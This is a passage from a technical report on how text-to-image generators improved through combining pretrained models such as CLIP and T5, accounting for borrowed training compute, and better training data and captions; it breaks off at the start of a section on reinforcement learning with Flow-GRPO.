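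Developers of stronger models have mostly used the savings to improve quality. Alibaba spent about as much on training Z-Image in 2025 as Stability AI did on Stable Diffusion three years earlier, and Z-Image scores 0.75 on GenEval without prompt rewriting.

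## What was gained by combining separately trained models?

In 2021 hobbyists got existing image generators to draw from written prompts by steering them with CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures and captions. This required no new training. In tests with human judges, CLIP improved how well pictures matched their prompts much more than how realistic they looked. Later generators improved further by using large language models. Much of the benefit came from the compute and data already used to train the borrowed models, which published training figures usually leave out.

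### How CLIP learned to match pictures and captions

CLIP's two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both networks from scratch on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for captions containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 captioned pictures for each.

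Every training step used 32,768 pairs. The program compared each picture with each caption in the batch, which makes about 1.07 billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Training raised the similarity of the real pairs and lowered that of all the others. The loss was

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

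Here $N$ is the number of pairs and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$. The left-hand fraction is the probability CLIP gives to the correct caption for a picture, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of the correct picture for a caption. $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Training also adjusts $\tau$, but the developers did not let it fall below 0.01.

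Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01, the right caption has a similarity of 0.30 and a single wrong caption has 0.25. The right caption then gets a probability of $e^{30}/(e^{30}+e^{25})$, or 99.3%. If all 32,767 wrong captions in the batch had a similarity of 0.25, its probability would be only about 0.5%. In a large batch, the right caption therefore needs a much larger lead in similarity to get a high probability.

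OpenAI chose this task because it made training efficient. A network that predicted captions word by word learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted a caption's words regardless of order. Training the simpler network to match whole captions to images increased its efficiency another fourfold.

The finished model could sort ImageNet's photographs by comparing each one with captions such as "a photo of a greenhouse". It got 76.2% right without training on ImageNet's labels, while an earlier system of this kind got 11.5%. It was poor at counting objects, which also limits its use for scoring generated pictures.

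### DALL-E: drawing many pictures and keeping the best

The simplest way to use CLIP is to select among finished pictures, a method called reranking. OpenAI did this with the first DALL-E, an autoregressive model with 12 billion parameters trained on 250 million captioned pictures (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*). The model handles up to 256 caption tokens and 1,024 picture tokens as a single sequence, so it learns to continue a caption with a picture.

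By default, DALL-E generated 512 pictures for each caption and CLIP selected the best match. Most of the published results therefore come from the two models combined. In one test, five people compared each DALL-E picture with one from DF-GAN, an earlier text-to-image GAN. Most of the five found DALL-E's picture more realistic for 90% of the captions and a better match to the caption for 93%.

Generating more candidates clearly improved both FID and the Inception Score on COCO up to about 32 pictures, and helped less after that. If CLIP's scores follow a bell curve, returns should diminish in a similar way. The best of 32 pictures would score on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 512 about 3.0, so gaining roughly one more standard deviation would take 16 times as much compute.

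A later OpenAI study makes it possible to separate CLIP's contribution from DALL-E's. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared DALL-E with GLIDE, a diffusion model trained on the same data with roughly the same compute. The researchers tested DALL-E with and without reranking, and at two temperatures. Temperature controls how strongly the model favors its most probable tokens. The table shows how often people preferred DALL-E's picture to GLIDE's, with ties counting as half a win.

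| DALL-E's temperature | CLIP reranking | Realism | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | no | 9% | 17% |
| 1.0 | yes | 11% | 29% |
| 0.85 | no | 16% | 20% |
| 0.85 | yes | 13% | 31% |

Reranking DALL-E's images with CLIP raised the share of comparisons they won on matching the caption by 11 or 12 percentage points. Their share of wins on realism rose by 2 points at one sampling temperature and fell by 3 at the other, changes close to what chance could produce with 1,000 comparisons per figure. CLIP's training rewards a match between picture and caption, so a badly drawn cat may score as well as a well-drawn one.

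GLIDE still won most comparisons, even though DALL-E was given extra compute to generate and discard candidates. GLIDE won partly because its pictures were sharper, as DALL-E's compressor blurs fine detail. When Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's pictures through the same compressor, its win rate for realism against reranked DALL-E fell from 89% to 72% at a temperature of 1.0. GLIDE still led clearly, so changing the generator improved realism more than using CLIP to choose among hundreds of pictures.

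### VQGAN+CLIP: steering a generator that already exists

CLIP can also guide a picture while the program is making it. Katherine Crowson devised the best-known early method, VQGAN+CLIP, which has been public since April 2021. Ryan Murdock (known as advadnoun), who had earlier combined CLIP with BigGAN, developed a very similar method at the same time but did not release it.

VQGAN is an image compressor, trained partly as a GAN, whose decoder turns a grid of latents into a picture. On its own it has no way to take a sentence as input. *VQGAN-CLIP* describes how CLIP supplies one:

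1. The program starts from random numbers and decodes them into a picture.
2. It makes many altered copies of the picture by cropping, flipping, tilting, recolouring and adding noise.
3. CLIP encodes the copies and the prompt. The loss measures the angle between their embeddings, averaged over the copies.
4. The program works backwards through CLIP and the decoder to find how each number in the latent should change to lower the loss, and adjusts the latent slightly.
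5. It repeats the process 400 times.

This is the same gradient method that trains a neural network, but here it changes only the latent of one picture, while the parameters of VQGAN and CLIP stay fixed. The altered copies are important because CLIP's signal from a single picture is noisy, and averaging over many copies cancels much of the noise. A user can also edit an existing photograph with the same program by starting from it instead of from random numbers.

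VQGAN+CLIP is the clearest example of a gain from combination alone. Neither model could generate an image from a sentence by itself, but together they could, without further training. There is no before-and-after quality score because VQGAN could not be tested on text prompts without CLIP.

VQGAN+CLIP's developers asked people to rate how well pictures matched 12 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN+CLIP averaged 4.6. Two versions of GLIDE averaged 2.3 and 3.3, and minDALL-E, an independent imitation of DALL-E, averaged 2.7. VQGAN+CLIP had the highest rating on 11 of the 12 prompts, even though each picture from the other models could be the best of five.

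These ratings exaggerate VQGAN+CLIP's advantage over the best models of the time. OpenAI did not give the developers access to the full DALL-E or GLIDE, so they compared it with small public versions. The public GLIDE had about a tenth of the full model's parameters, and OpenAI had removed pictures of people from its training data. The developers also wrote the prompts themselves, drawing on their experience with these models. When Google later compared its Imagen model with VQGAN+CLIP on harder prompts, people strongly preferred Imagen.

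VQGAN+CLIP needs less compute for training but more for every picture. One picture took 188 seconds on a V100 chip, compared with 10 for the small GLIDE. By the developers' estimate, GLIDE would have to make about 384,000 pictures before its faster generation made up for its 19,200 V100-hours of training. For a hobbyist who wanted a few hundred pictures, VQGAN+CLIP took far less compute overall, and it ran on a free online service. By early 2022 people had used it more than 10 million times on commercial websites.

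### CLIP guidance loses to classifier-free guidance

CLIP can also replace the image classifier in classifier guidance, so a user can steer a diffusion model with any caption instead of one of 1,000 categories.

Nichol and colleagues trained a version of CLIP on noisy pictures for this purpose and compared it with classifier-free guidance. People judged pairs of pictures, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores. The table shows how many points each method gained over no guidance.

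| Method | Realism | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 0 |
| CLIP guidance | 15.4 | 135.5 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 171.3 | 217.1 |

These scores imply that CLIP guidance would beat no guidance in 69% of comparisons for matching the caption but only 52% for realism. DALL-E's reranking showed the same pattern. Classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance in 62% of comparisons for matching the caption and 71% for realism, and it needs no second model.

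Guidance also mattered more than the size of the generator. In a separate comparison, a 300-million-parameter version of GLIDE with classifier-free guidance scored 28.2 for realism, while the 3.5-billion-parameter version without guidance scored −23.9. The smaller model also led by 98 points for matching the caption. The larger model with guidance scored higher than both.

CLIP guidance was therefore a temporary solution. It let people use generators that had not been trained on captions, but once developers trained diffusion models on captioned pictures, they could use a better method that didn't require a separate model.

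### DALL-E 2: drawing from CLIP's embeddings

For DALL-E 2, OpenAI made CLIP part of the generator. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, and DALL-E 2 does the reverse. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls the design unCLIP.

It works in two main stages. A network with a billion parameters, the prior, takes the caption and predicts the embedding CLIP would give to a suitable picture. A diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters, the decoder, then draws a picture from that embedding. In symbols,

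$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z, y)\,P(z \mid y)$$

where $y$ is the caption, $z$ is the image embedding and $x$ is the picture. The prior supplies $P(z \mid y)$ and the decoder supplies $P(x \mid z, y)$. CLIP's own parameters stay fixed while the other two networks learn.

CLIP's embedding of a caption has the same length as its embedding of an image, so the decoder can take the caption embedding directly, without a prior. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with small models. A decoder trained on image embeddings had an FID of 16.55 when given caption embeddings. A decoder trained on caption embeddings from the start reached 9.16, and the full design with a prior reached 7.99. People preferred the full design to the caption-trained decoder in 57% of comparisons for realism and 53% for matching the caption, though the second figure is within the margin of error of a tie.

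The comparison with GLIDE is more informative about CLIP's contribution, since DALL-E 2's decoder has the same design and size as GLIDE. People preferred DALL-E 2 in 48.9% of comparisons for realism, practically a tie, in 45.3% for matching the caption, and in 70.5% for variety. However, the decoder trained for 800,000 steps and GLIDE's main network for 2.5 million, and DALL-E 2 also had a prior.

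DALL-E 2 produced more varied pictures than GLIDE because of the order of its stages. When a user strengthens guidance in GLIDE, the camera angle, colours and sizes in different pictures become more alike. In DALL-E 2, the embedding fixes each picture's content before guidance acts on the decoder, so stronger guidance improves the lighting and shadows without making the scenes more alike.

DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at attaching colours to the right objects. When asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, it often mixed up the colours. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that CLIP's embedding does not record which colour belongs to which object. They found some support for this when they encoded existing pictures with CLIP and redrew them with the decoder, without using captions. The new pictures often had the right objects and colours in the wrong combinations.

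CLIP's training is a likely cause. CLIP learned to match images with their captions in batches of 32,768 pairs from the web. A batch rarely includes captions for both a red cube on a blue cube and a blue cube on a red cube, so CLIP can usually find the right caption without recording the arrangement. But CLIP embeddings aren't the only cause of such errors. The first DALL-E did not generate images from them, and when asked for a hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes put sweaters on both animals.

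The decoder also received the caption, through the same kind of text network that GLIDE used. Ramesh and colleagues hoped this would supply what CLIP left out, but it helped little. DALL-E 2 was also poor at spelling. When prompted for a sign that says "deep learning", it produced garbled letters, perhaps because the embedding doesn't record spelling precisely.

Using CLIP only to score pictures discards information in its embeddings that a decoder can recover. Ramesh and colleagues tested a photograph of an apple with a paper label reading "iPod", and CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.98% confidence. When the decoder generated new pictures from the photograph's embedding, it produced apples and never an iPod.

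DALL-E 2 also benefited from CLIP's larger training set. OpenAI trained this version of CLIP on about 650 million pictures but the rest of the system on only about 250 million of them, because adding the other, noisier pictures to the generator's training had made its output worse in early tests. Through CLIP, the generator could still benefit from those noisier pictures.

### Imagen: a language model as the text encoder

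A month after DALL-E 2, Google presented Imagen, which also combined separately trained models. *Image Generation Models* (2026) notes that Imagen has a simpler design than DALL-E 2 but a very large text encoder, T5-XXL. Google had trained this encoder only on text. It turns the prompt into a sequence of embeddings, one for each token, and the diffusion model can use all of them at every step. In DALL-E 2, by contrast, CLIP's embedding compresses the whole picture into one list of numbers.

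Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, tested whether a larger text encoder or a larger image network helps more. They held the diffusion model at 300 million parameters and tried five sizes of the T5 text encoder, up to T5-XXL with 4.6 billion parameters. They also enlarged the image network, a U-Net, from 300 million to 2 billion parameters. For each model, they plotted a curve of FID against CLIP score by varying the guidance strength. Both changes improved the curve, but enlarging the text encoder improved it more.

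The U-Net grew less than sevenfold, while the largest T5 is more than a hundred times the size of the smallest, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a parameter to the text encoder helps more than adding one to the U-Net. It does show that using a bigger text encoder is an efficient way to improve the model, because the developer can compute the embeddings of all the captions once, store them and train without loading the encoder.

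Saharia and colleagues also compared T5-XXL with CLIP's text encoder. The two scored similarly on COCO's everyday captions. They then wrote DrawBench, about 200 harder prompts in 11 categories, including colours, counting, positions and lettering. One prompt asks for a black apple and a green backpack, and another for a horse riding an astronaut. The researchers trained two billion-parameter diffusion models, one with each encoder, and asked 25 people to judge every category. People preferred the T5-XXL version in all 11.

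This result suggests that a language model handles complicated sentences better than CLIP does, but it doesn't show why. T5-XXL's advantage could come from being far larger than CLIP's text encoder (which has 63 million parameters in its basic size), from its 800 gigabytes of training text, or from having learned language instead of learning to match text to pictures.

People rated the complete Imagen system's pictures almost as accurate for COCO's captions as the original photographs, at 91.4 points out of 100 compared with 91.9. They still chose the photograph as more realistic about 60% of the time. On DrawBench, people preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for realism in all 11 categories and for matching the prompt in 7. Its advantage was especially large for colours, positions and lettering, where CLIP's embeddings are weak.

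The text encoder accounted for only part of that lead. Imagen's developers also fixed a problem with strong guidance, which pushes pixel values beyond their normal range and produces garish colours. Imagen rescales the values at each step, so it could use stronger guidance than earlier models.

Imagen's comparison with GLIDE comes closest to testing a separately trained text encoder against one trained with the image generator. GLIDE's text network had about 1.2 billion parameters and learned only from picture captions, together with the rest of the model. People preferred Imagen for matching the prompt in 8 of 11 categories. But Imagen was also trained on about 860 million captioned pictures, compared with about 250 million for GLIDE, so the preference can't be attributed to the encoder alone.

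### Chained upscalers

GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen, like the two-stage version of ADM, draw a picture 64 pixels wide and pass it to separate diffusion models that enlarge it. Imagen's main network has 2 billion parameters. A second model, with 600 million parameters, enlarges the picture to 256 pixels wide, and a third, with 400 million, enlarges it to 1,024. The final picture has 256 times as many pixels as the first.

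Small faults can grow as a picture passes from one model to the next. Developers therefore add noise or blur to the small pictures during training, so that the upscaler learns not to rely on every detail. An upscaler also can't recover details that the small picture never contained. Ramesh and colleagues blamed the 64-pixel starting size for DALL-E 2's vague rendering of busy scenes such as Times Square.

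These upscalers are a weaker example of combining separately trained models than CLIP or T5, because the same teams trained them for the same product. They saved computation but added no knowledge from another field. Latent diffusion does a similar job with a single decoder, and most later models use it instead.

### Rewriters, planners and single multimodal models

After Imagen, developers adopted larger and more capable language models. Stable Diffusion 3 used T5-XXL together with two CLIP text encoders, and Stability AI tested T5-XXL's contribution by generating pictures without it. People chose the reduced version's pictures over the full version's 50% of the time for appearance, 46% for following the prompt and 38% for lettering, so T5-XXL helped most with lettering and hardly at all with appearance.

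Qwen-Image's encoder is Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that takes pictures as well as text. The encoder can therefore process an editing instruction together with the picture the user wants to change.

A language model can also work on the prompt before the image generator receives it. With DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand short requests into detailed descriptions. For example, "a greenhouse in a snow globe" might become a paragraph about the plants, the glass and the light. Rewriting the prompt can improve a picture without any change to the generator, though the language model may add things the user didn't want. The language model can go further and plan the picture by looking up facts and deciding what belongs where, as OpenAI says ChatGPT Images 2.0 does.

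The closest way to combine language and image models is to use a single network for both tasks. Tencent's published details establish that HunyuanImage 3.0 works this way. It predicts text one token at a time and generates pictures by diffusion. Tencent built it on an existing language model, and only about 13 billion of its 80 billion parameters are active for each token.

Companies disclose much less about the strongest commercial systems. Google says that Nano Banana Pro is built on its language model Gemini 3 Pro, but not how the model's output becomes pixels. OpenAI has described what GPT Image 2 can do but not how it is designed, and its per-token pricing is only weak evidence that part of it is autoregressive. It is hard to tell from outside whether one network both plans and draws the image or a language model sends a detailed plan to a separate image generator.

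It is also unclear how much a single network adds. On GenEval, Qwen-Image, a diffusion network that uses a separate language model as its encoder, did about as well as GPT Image 1, which came out of OpenAI's work on GPT-4o. A separate language model was therefore enough, at least for counting and arranging a few objects. Most of the leaders in preference ratings in late 2026 come from companies with their own large language models. That fits the idea that the language model helps, but these companies also have more money, data and chips than most of their rivals.

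### Counting the compute of borrowed models

Published training totals usually cover only the new part of a system. *VQGAN-CLIP* lists its training compute as zero V100-hours, which is correct if only the work of combining the models is counted. But OpenAI had trained CLIP's largest vision-transformer version on 256 V100s for 12 days, or about 73,700 V100-hours. At 30% utilisation, that is 1.0 × 10²² FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. The VQGAN+CLIP pair probably used a smaller version, since the two models together have only 227 million parameters.

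In Abra, the 2026 study of scaling laws, Chickering and colleagues also left the text encoder out of both the parameter counts and the compute. The encoder was a fixed language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. With 4 billion parameters, it is twice as large as their largest image generator and about 67 times as large as their smallest.

Even running such an encoder takes a noticeable amount of compute. A single pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The study's ratio of text to image tokens implies captions of roughly 256 tokens, so encoding one takes about

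$$2 \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \times 256 \approx 2.0 \times 10^{12} \text{ FLOP}$$

Training the smallest generator on a picture takes only about 3.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP, less than a fifth of what it takes to encode the caption. For the largest generator, the picture takes 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP, about six times as much as the caption. Storing the encoded captions for reuse would lower the encoder's share. Leaving out the encoder's compute makes the smallest generators look much less demanding than they were, but it doesn't undermine the study's comparison of generators, because they all used the same encoder.

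The encoder's own training is a far larger omission. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Qwen3-4B took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Z-Image uses the same encoder. The table adds the training compute of the borrowed text encoder to that of each model, using estimates from earlier sections for the other figures.

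| Image model | Own training (FLOP) | Text encoder from | Training of that model (FLOP) | Total compared with own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 5.0 × 10²² | CLIP | 1.0 × 10²² | 1.2 times |
| Imagen | 1.5 × 10²² | T5-XXL | 3.3 × 10²² | 3.2 times |
| Z-Image | 4.5 × 10²³ | Qwen3-4B | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.9 times |
| Abra, largest budget | 1 × 10²² | Qwen3-4B | 8.6 × 10²³ | 87 times |

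These totals leave out borrowed compressors and the models that wrote captions for the training pictures. They also count the whole borrowed model toward each generator's total, although Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder and many other projects use that encoder too.

Whether to count Qwen3-4B's training depends on what the total is for. A company estimating the cost of a new image model can leave it out, because Qwen3-4B is free to download. An estimate of how much computation the world needed before such a model was possible should include it. Dividing that training among all the models that use the encoder would be fairer than counting it in full for each one, but nobody knows how many there are.

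Counting the compute used to train borrowed parts can greatly change an estimate of algorithmic progress. By the totals given earlier, Stable Diffusion used about 145 times as many operations as MicroDiT, the Sony AI model with similar test scores. Adding 1.0 × 10²² FLOP to each total for a text encoder like CLIP lowers the ratio to about 6. The 145-fold saving in MicroDiT's own training was real, but it was possible only because others had already trained the parts its developers borrowed.

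### Is combination a separate cause?

One view is that combining models only reuses old compute and data. Using CLIP gives an image generator the benefit of training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and using T5-XXL gives it the benefit of training on 800 gigabytes of text. REPA likewise reuses DINOv2's training. If a researcher counted all of that compute and data, there might be little improvement left to attribute to the combination itself.

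The history of BigGAN is evidence against the strongest version of this view. The model had existed for more than two years when Murdock connected it to CLIP, which allowed it to generate images from sentences. Neither model needed further training, so the new ability came from a change of method rather than more training compute.

Combining models can also let an image generator benefit from data that wouldn't help to train it directly, because a separate model first learns something useful from that data. T5-XXL's training text contains no pictures, so it can't train an image generator by itself. The noisy pictures that improved CLIP made DALL-E 2's generator worse when it was trained on them.

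Combining models, however, was not always the only or best way to gain an ability, though it may have been the quickest. Classifier-free guidance beat CLIP guidance without needing a second model, and GLIDE beat DALL-E even when DALL-E had CLIP's help. GLIDE, whose text network was trained from scratch, also handled colours better than DALL-E 2.

A fair test would give two teams the same total compute, including any used to train pretrained models. One team would train a complete generator from scratch, and the other would train an encoder and a generator separately and then join them. None of the experiments above did this. Imagen's encoder test is the closest, but it used only pretrained encoders and excluded the compute used to train them.

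On this evidence, combining models is best seen as a kind of algorithmic progress whose value depends on what others have already trained. The gains can arrive suddenly, as they did in the months after OpenAI released CLIP, and the person combining the models can spend almost nothing. Any division of the credit should count CLIP's training either as part of the compute and data behind a picture or as part of the gain from combination, since counting it under both would credit the same work twice.

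## How much of the gain came from training data?

Image generators improved partly because their training sets grew from about a million labelled photographs to billions of captioned ones, and partly because the data got better. The effect of quality has been measured most clearly. When Photoroom trained the same network on the same pictures with long captions instead of short ones, its FID was half as high (lower is better). A French team raised a model's GenEval score from 0.11 to 0.55 by changing only the captions of ImageNet's photographs. Fine-tuning on 2,000 excellent pictures, or on automatic scores, also produced large gains but sometimes reduced variety or realism.

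### From ImageNet to LAION

BigGAN learned from ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs, each with a single category label. A text-to-image model needs sentences, which take people much longer to write than labels. Developers therefore turned to the web, where many pictures come with alt text, a short description that a page's author adds for screen readers and search engines. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) lists most of the dataset sizes below.

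| Collection | Pictures with text | Kind of text | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 330,000 | captions written for the purpose | yes |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | category labels | yes |
| CC12M | 12 million | alt text | yes |
| YFCC100M | 100 million | text by Flickr users | yes |
| DALL-E's training set | 250 million | web text | no |
| CLIP's training set | 400 million | web text | no |
| ALIGN | 1.8 billion | alt text | no |
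| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | alt text | yes |

DALL-E's training set was about 190 times the size of ImageNet, but OpenAI kept it private. LAION, a non-profit group, built a public one from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Its programs extracted pictures with alt text and dropped those with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. They then scored each pair with CLIP and kept those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.28 for English text or 0.26 for other languages. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion pairs.

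A cut-off like 0.28 has no fixed meaning, because each version of CLIP gives different scores. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that DataComp, a later project, kept the highest-scoring 30% of its pairs. That meant a cut-off of 0.281 with the small version of CLIP that LAION used, but 0.243 with a larger one.

The choice of filter matters even when the amount of training is the same. *DataComp* (2023) compares CLIP models that were each trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats. A model trained on 13 million image-text pairs chosen by LAION's rules classified 23.0% of ImageNet's photographs correctly. Another, trained on 14 million pairs that had high CLIP scores and resembled ImageNet's pictures, classified 29.7% correctly. The second filter had an advantage because it selected pictures like those in the test, and neither model generates images.

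Developers of image generators have filtered much harder than LAION did. In *YaART*, Kastryulin, Konev and colleagues (2024) started from 110 billion pairs held by the Russian company Yandex and kept 330 million, or 0.3%. They discarded unattractive, blurred and watermarked pictures, then had people grade 66,000 pairs for attractiveness, descriptiveness and relevance. A classifier trained on those grades ranked the rest. In their tests, models trained on smaller sets of better pictures did about as well as models trained on larger sets. Better pictures can therefore make up for having fewer of them, to some extent, though adding more pictures of equal quality might still help.

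### DALL-E 3's machine-written captions

Filtering can remove bad captions, but it can't add details that a caption lacks. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues) gives examples of alt text from OpenAI's data. The text for a picture of a bathtub advertised a plumbing shop, and the text for a picture of a jar of rhubarb liqueur was "23 (19 of 30) 1200". Even accurate captions usually leave out the background, the number of objects, their positions and any lettering.

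OpenAI therefore built a captioner for DALL-E 3, released in 2023. The captioner is a language model that predicts each word of a caption from the previous words and CLIP's embedding of the picture. At first it left out details, just as web captions do. The team then fine-tuned one version on a small set of captions that describe only the main subject, and another on long captions that also cover the surroundings, colours, style and visible text. They ran both versions on every training picture.

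To test the captions, Betker and colleagues trained three identical diffusion models on the same pictures for 500,000 steps, with 2,048 pictures per step. The first used only the original captions, the second used 95% short machine-written captions, and the third used 95% long machine-written ones. The team then generated 50,000 pictures with each model and scored them with CLIP.

With web captions as prompts, the long-caption model scored about 27.1 and the original-caption model about 26.8, where the score is the cosine times 100. The gap was much clearer with long machine-written prompts, although all the scores in that test lay between about 31.0 and 33.5. The same captioner wrote those prompts and the training captions, so part of that gap may reflect familiarity with its style.

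The remaining 5% of original captions are meant to keep the image model from depending on patterns in the machine-written ones. If every machine-written caption begins with "a" or ends with a full stop, for example, the model may do worse with prompts that people write. The team compared mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% long machine-written captions. They dropped the 65% run midway because it was far behind. Among the others, a higher share always gave a better CLIP score, and DALL-E 3 used 95%.

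A model trained on long descriptions works best with long prompts, so OpenAI has GPT-4 expand what users type. A version of GPT-4 that takes images as input judged how often each model's picture was correct on DrawBench, the set of hard prompts from the Imagen project.

| Model | Original prompts | Prompts expanded by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
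| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% |

Expanding the prompts raised DALL-E 3's score by 10.6 points and the other models' scores by about 4, as one would expect if training on detailed captions teaches a model to use detail. Betker and colleagues warn that DALL-E 3 also had many other improvements, which they lacked the time and compute to test separately. Its 21-point lead over DALL-E 2 on the original prompts therefore doesn't measure the effect of recaptioning alone.

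DALL-E 3's faults are further evidence that captions shape what a model learns. The captioner was unreliable about where objects were, and so was DALL-E 3 when given phrases such as "to the left of". The captioner also invented species names for plants and birds, and DALL-E 3 drew named species badly. But the team took care that the captioner recorded prominent words in pictures, and DALL-E 3 could write words, though often with missing or extra letters.

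### Changing only the captions

Photoroom found a much larger effect in a test published on Hugging Face. The team trained its PRX model twice on the same million pictures, once with long captions and once with short ones. For a picture of a rabbit, the long caption was a paragraph about its fur, the wheelbarrow behind it, the fallen leaves and the light. The short caption was a single line saying that a rabbit was sitting on a wooden table. The FID was 18.20 with long captions and 36.84 with short ones. Distances based on CLIP and DINOv2 features also more than doubled with short captions.

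The averaging that makes one-step diffusion pictures blurry helps explain why. A long caption leaves fewer possible pictures to average over, so the model gets a clearer target. But Photoroom doesn't say which prompts it used for the test. If they were long, the model trained on short captions was at a disadvantage.

Training length may be another reason Photoroom found a bigger difference than OpenAI. Photoroom's models trained on about 26 million pictures, counting repeats, and OpenAI's on about a billion. Good captions may speed up early learning more than they improve the final result. The two teams also used different measures, so this is only a guess.

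Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?*, ran a similar test with ImageNet, which has no captions. They wrote one set of the simplest possible captions, such as "An image of golden retriever", and used an existing captioning model to make a second set that described each picture in full. They trained two networks, a diffusion transformer and a design called TextRIN, on each set.

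| Network | Captions | FID, ImageNet | FID, COCO | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer | category name | 20.14 | 71.00 | 0.11 |
| Diffusion transformer | full description | 6.29 | 45.71 | 0.55 |
| TextRIN | category name | 84.77 | 46.35 | 0.17 |
| TextRIN | full description | 6.16 | 49.89 | 0.55 |

Stable Diffusion XL also scores 0.55 on GenEval, but it was trained on far more pictures. The simple captions contain only about a thousand concepts and no words for position or colour. They never mention people, although people appear in many of the photographs. If the caption for a photograph of a retriever on grass mentions only the retriever, the model may learn to treat the grass as part of the dog.

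The COCO column shows why developers still wanted large collections. Even with full descriptions, the ImageNet models' FID was at least four times that of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most ImageNet photographs show a single main object, so they are a poor guide to how everyday scenes look. Captions can teach a model how to combine things, but not how to draw subjects that are missing from the pictures. The two latent models also began to overfit after about 200,000 steps, fitting the training pictures too closely and getting worse at new prompts.

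### Fine-tuning on 2,000 excellent pictures

A model trained on billions of web pictures can produce beautiful pictures but often produces mediocre ones, because most of its examples were mediocre. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) at Meta tried to correct this with a short final round of training. They first trained a 2.8-billion-parameter diffusion model on 1.1 billion pictures. For the final round, automatic filters, including one based on likes, reduced a pool of billions of pictures to 200,000. General annotators cut those to 20,000, and specialists in photography chose the best 2,000 for their composition, lighting, colour and story. People wrote the captions.

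Five people compared each pair of pictures, one made before this round and one after. They found the tuned model's picture more attractive for 82.9% of one set of prompts and the original model's for 15.4%. On prompts based on what users ask for, the split was 91.2% to 7.9%. The tuned model also followed prompts more faithfully, perhaps because of the handwritten captions, though many of those comparisons were ties.

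The team repeated the tuning with fewer pictures and compared each result with Stable Diffusion XL.

| Pictures used for tuning | Preferred to Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% |
| 100 | 60.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% |

The first 100 pictures produced 84% of the gain. A model can't learn much about the world from 100 pictures, so Dai and colleagues conclude that the model could already make attractive pictures and that tuning taught it to do so consistently. The method also improved two other kinds of generator, including one that worked directly on pixels.

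It is easy to tune a model too much. With 64 pictures per step and up to 15,000 steps, the model could train on each of the 2,000 pictures 480 times. The team stopped there even though the loss was still falling, because longer training would have made the model worse at subjects outside the small set. Tuning also didn't fix objects that the model had never learned to draw properly.

### Learning from people's choices

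Choosing between two pictures is easier for most people than finding an excellent one. Diffusion-DPO, a method from 2023, trains directly on such choices. Each example consists of a prompt, a preferred picture and a rejected one. The program adds noise to both and measures how well the model predicts that noise, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Leaving out some constants, the loss is

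$$L = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big)$$

Here $d_w$ is the model's squared error on the preferred picture minus the frozen copy's, and $d_l$ is the same difference for the rejected picture. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the training. The loss falls as the model gets better at the preferred picture relative to the rejected one.

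*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports scores for Stable Diffusion XL before and after preference training. On one set of prompts, Diffusion-DPO raised the ImageReward score from 0.51 to 0.76, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it only to 0.58. A separate aesthetic score stayed at 5.99 with Diffusion-DPO. All of these scores are automatic, and the paper reporting them proposes a competing method.

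The loss depends only on the difference between the two errors, so it can fall even when the model gets worse at both pictures. For example, if the error rises by 0.1 on the preferred picture and by 0.3 on the rejected one, the loss falls because the rejected picture's error rose by 0.2 more. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that Diffusion-DPO drifts towards oversaturated or distorted images as training continues, and proposes a safeguard against it.

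### Rewarding the model's own pictures

Reinforcement learning needs no new pictures because the model generates its own. A program scores them, and training makes high-scoring results more likely. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model.

For each prompt, the model draws a group of pictures. The program compares each picture's reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

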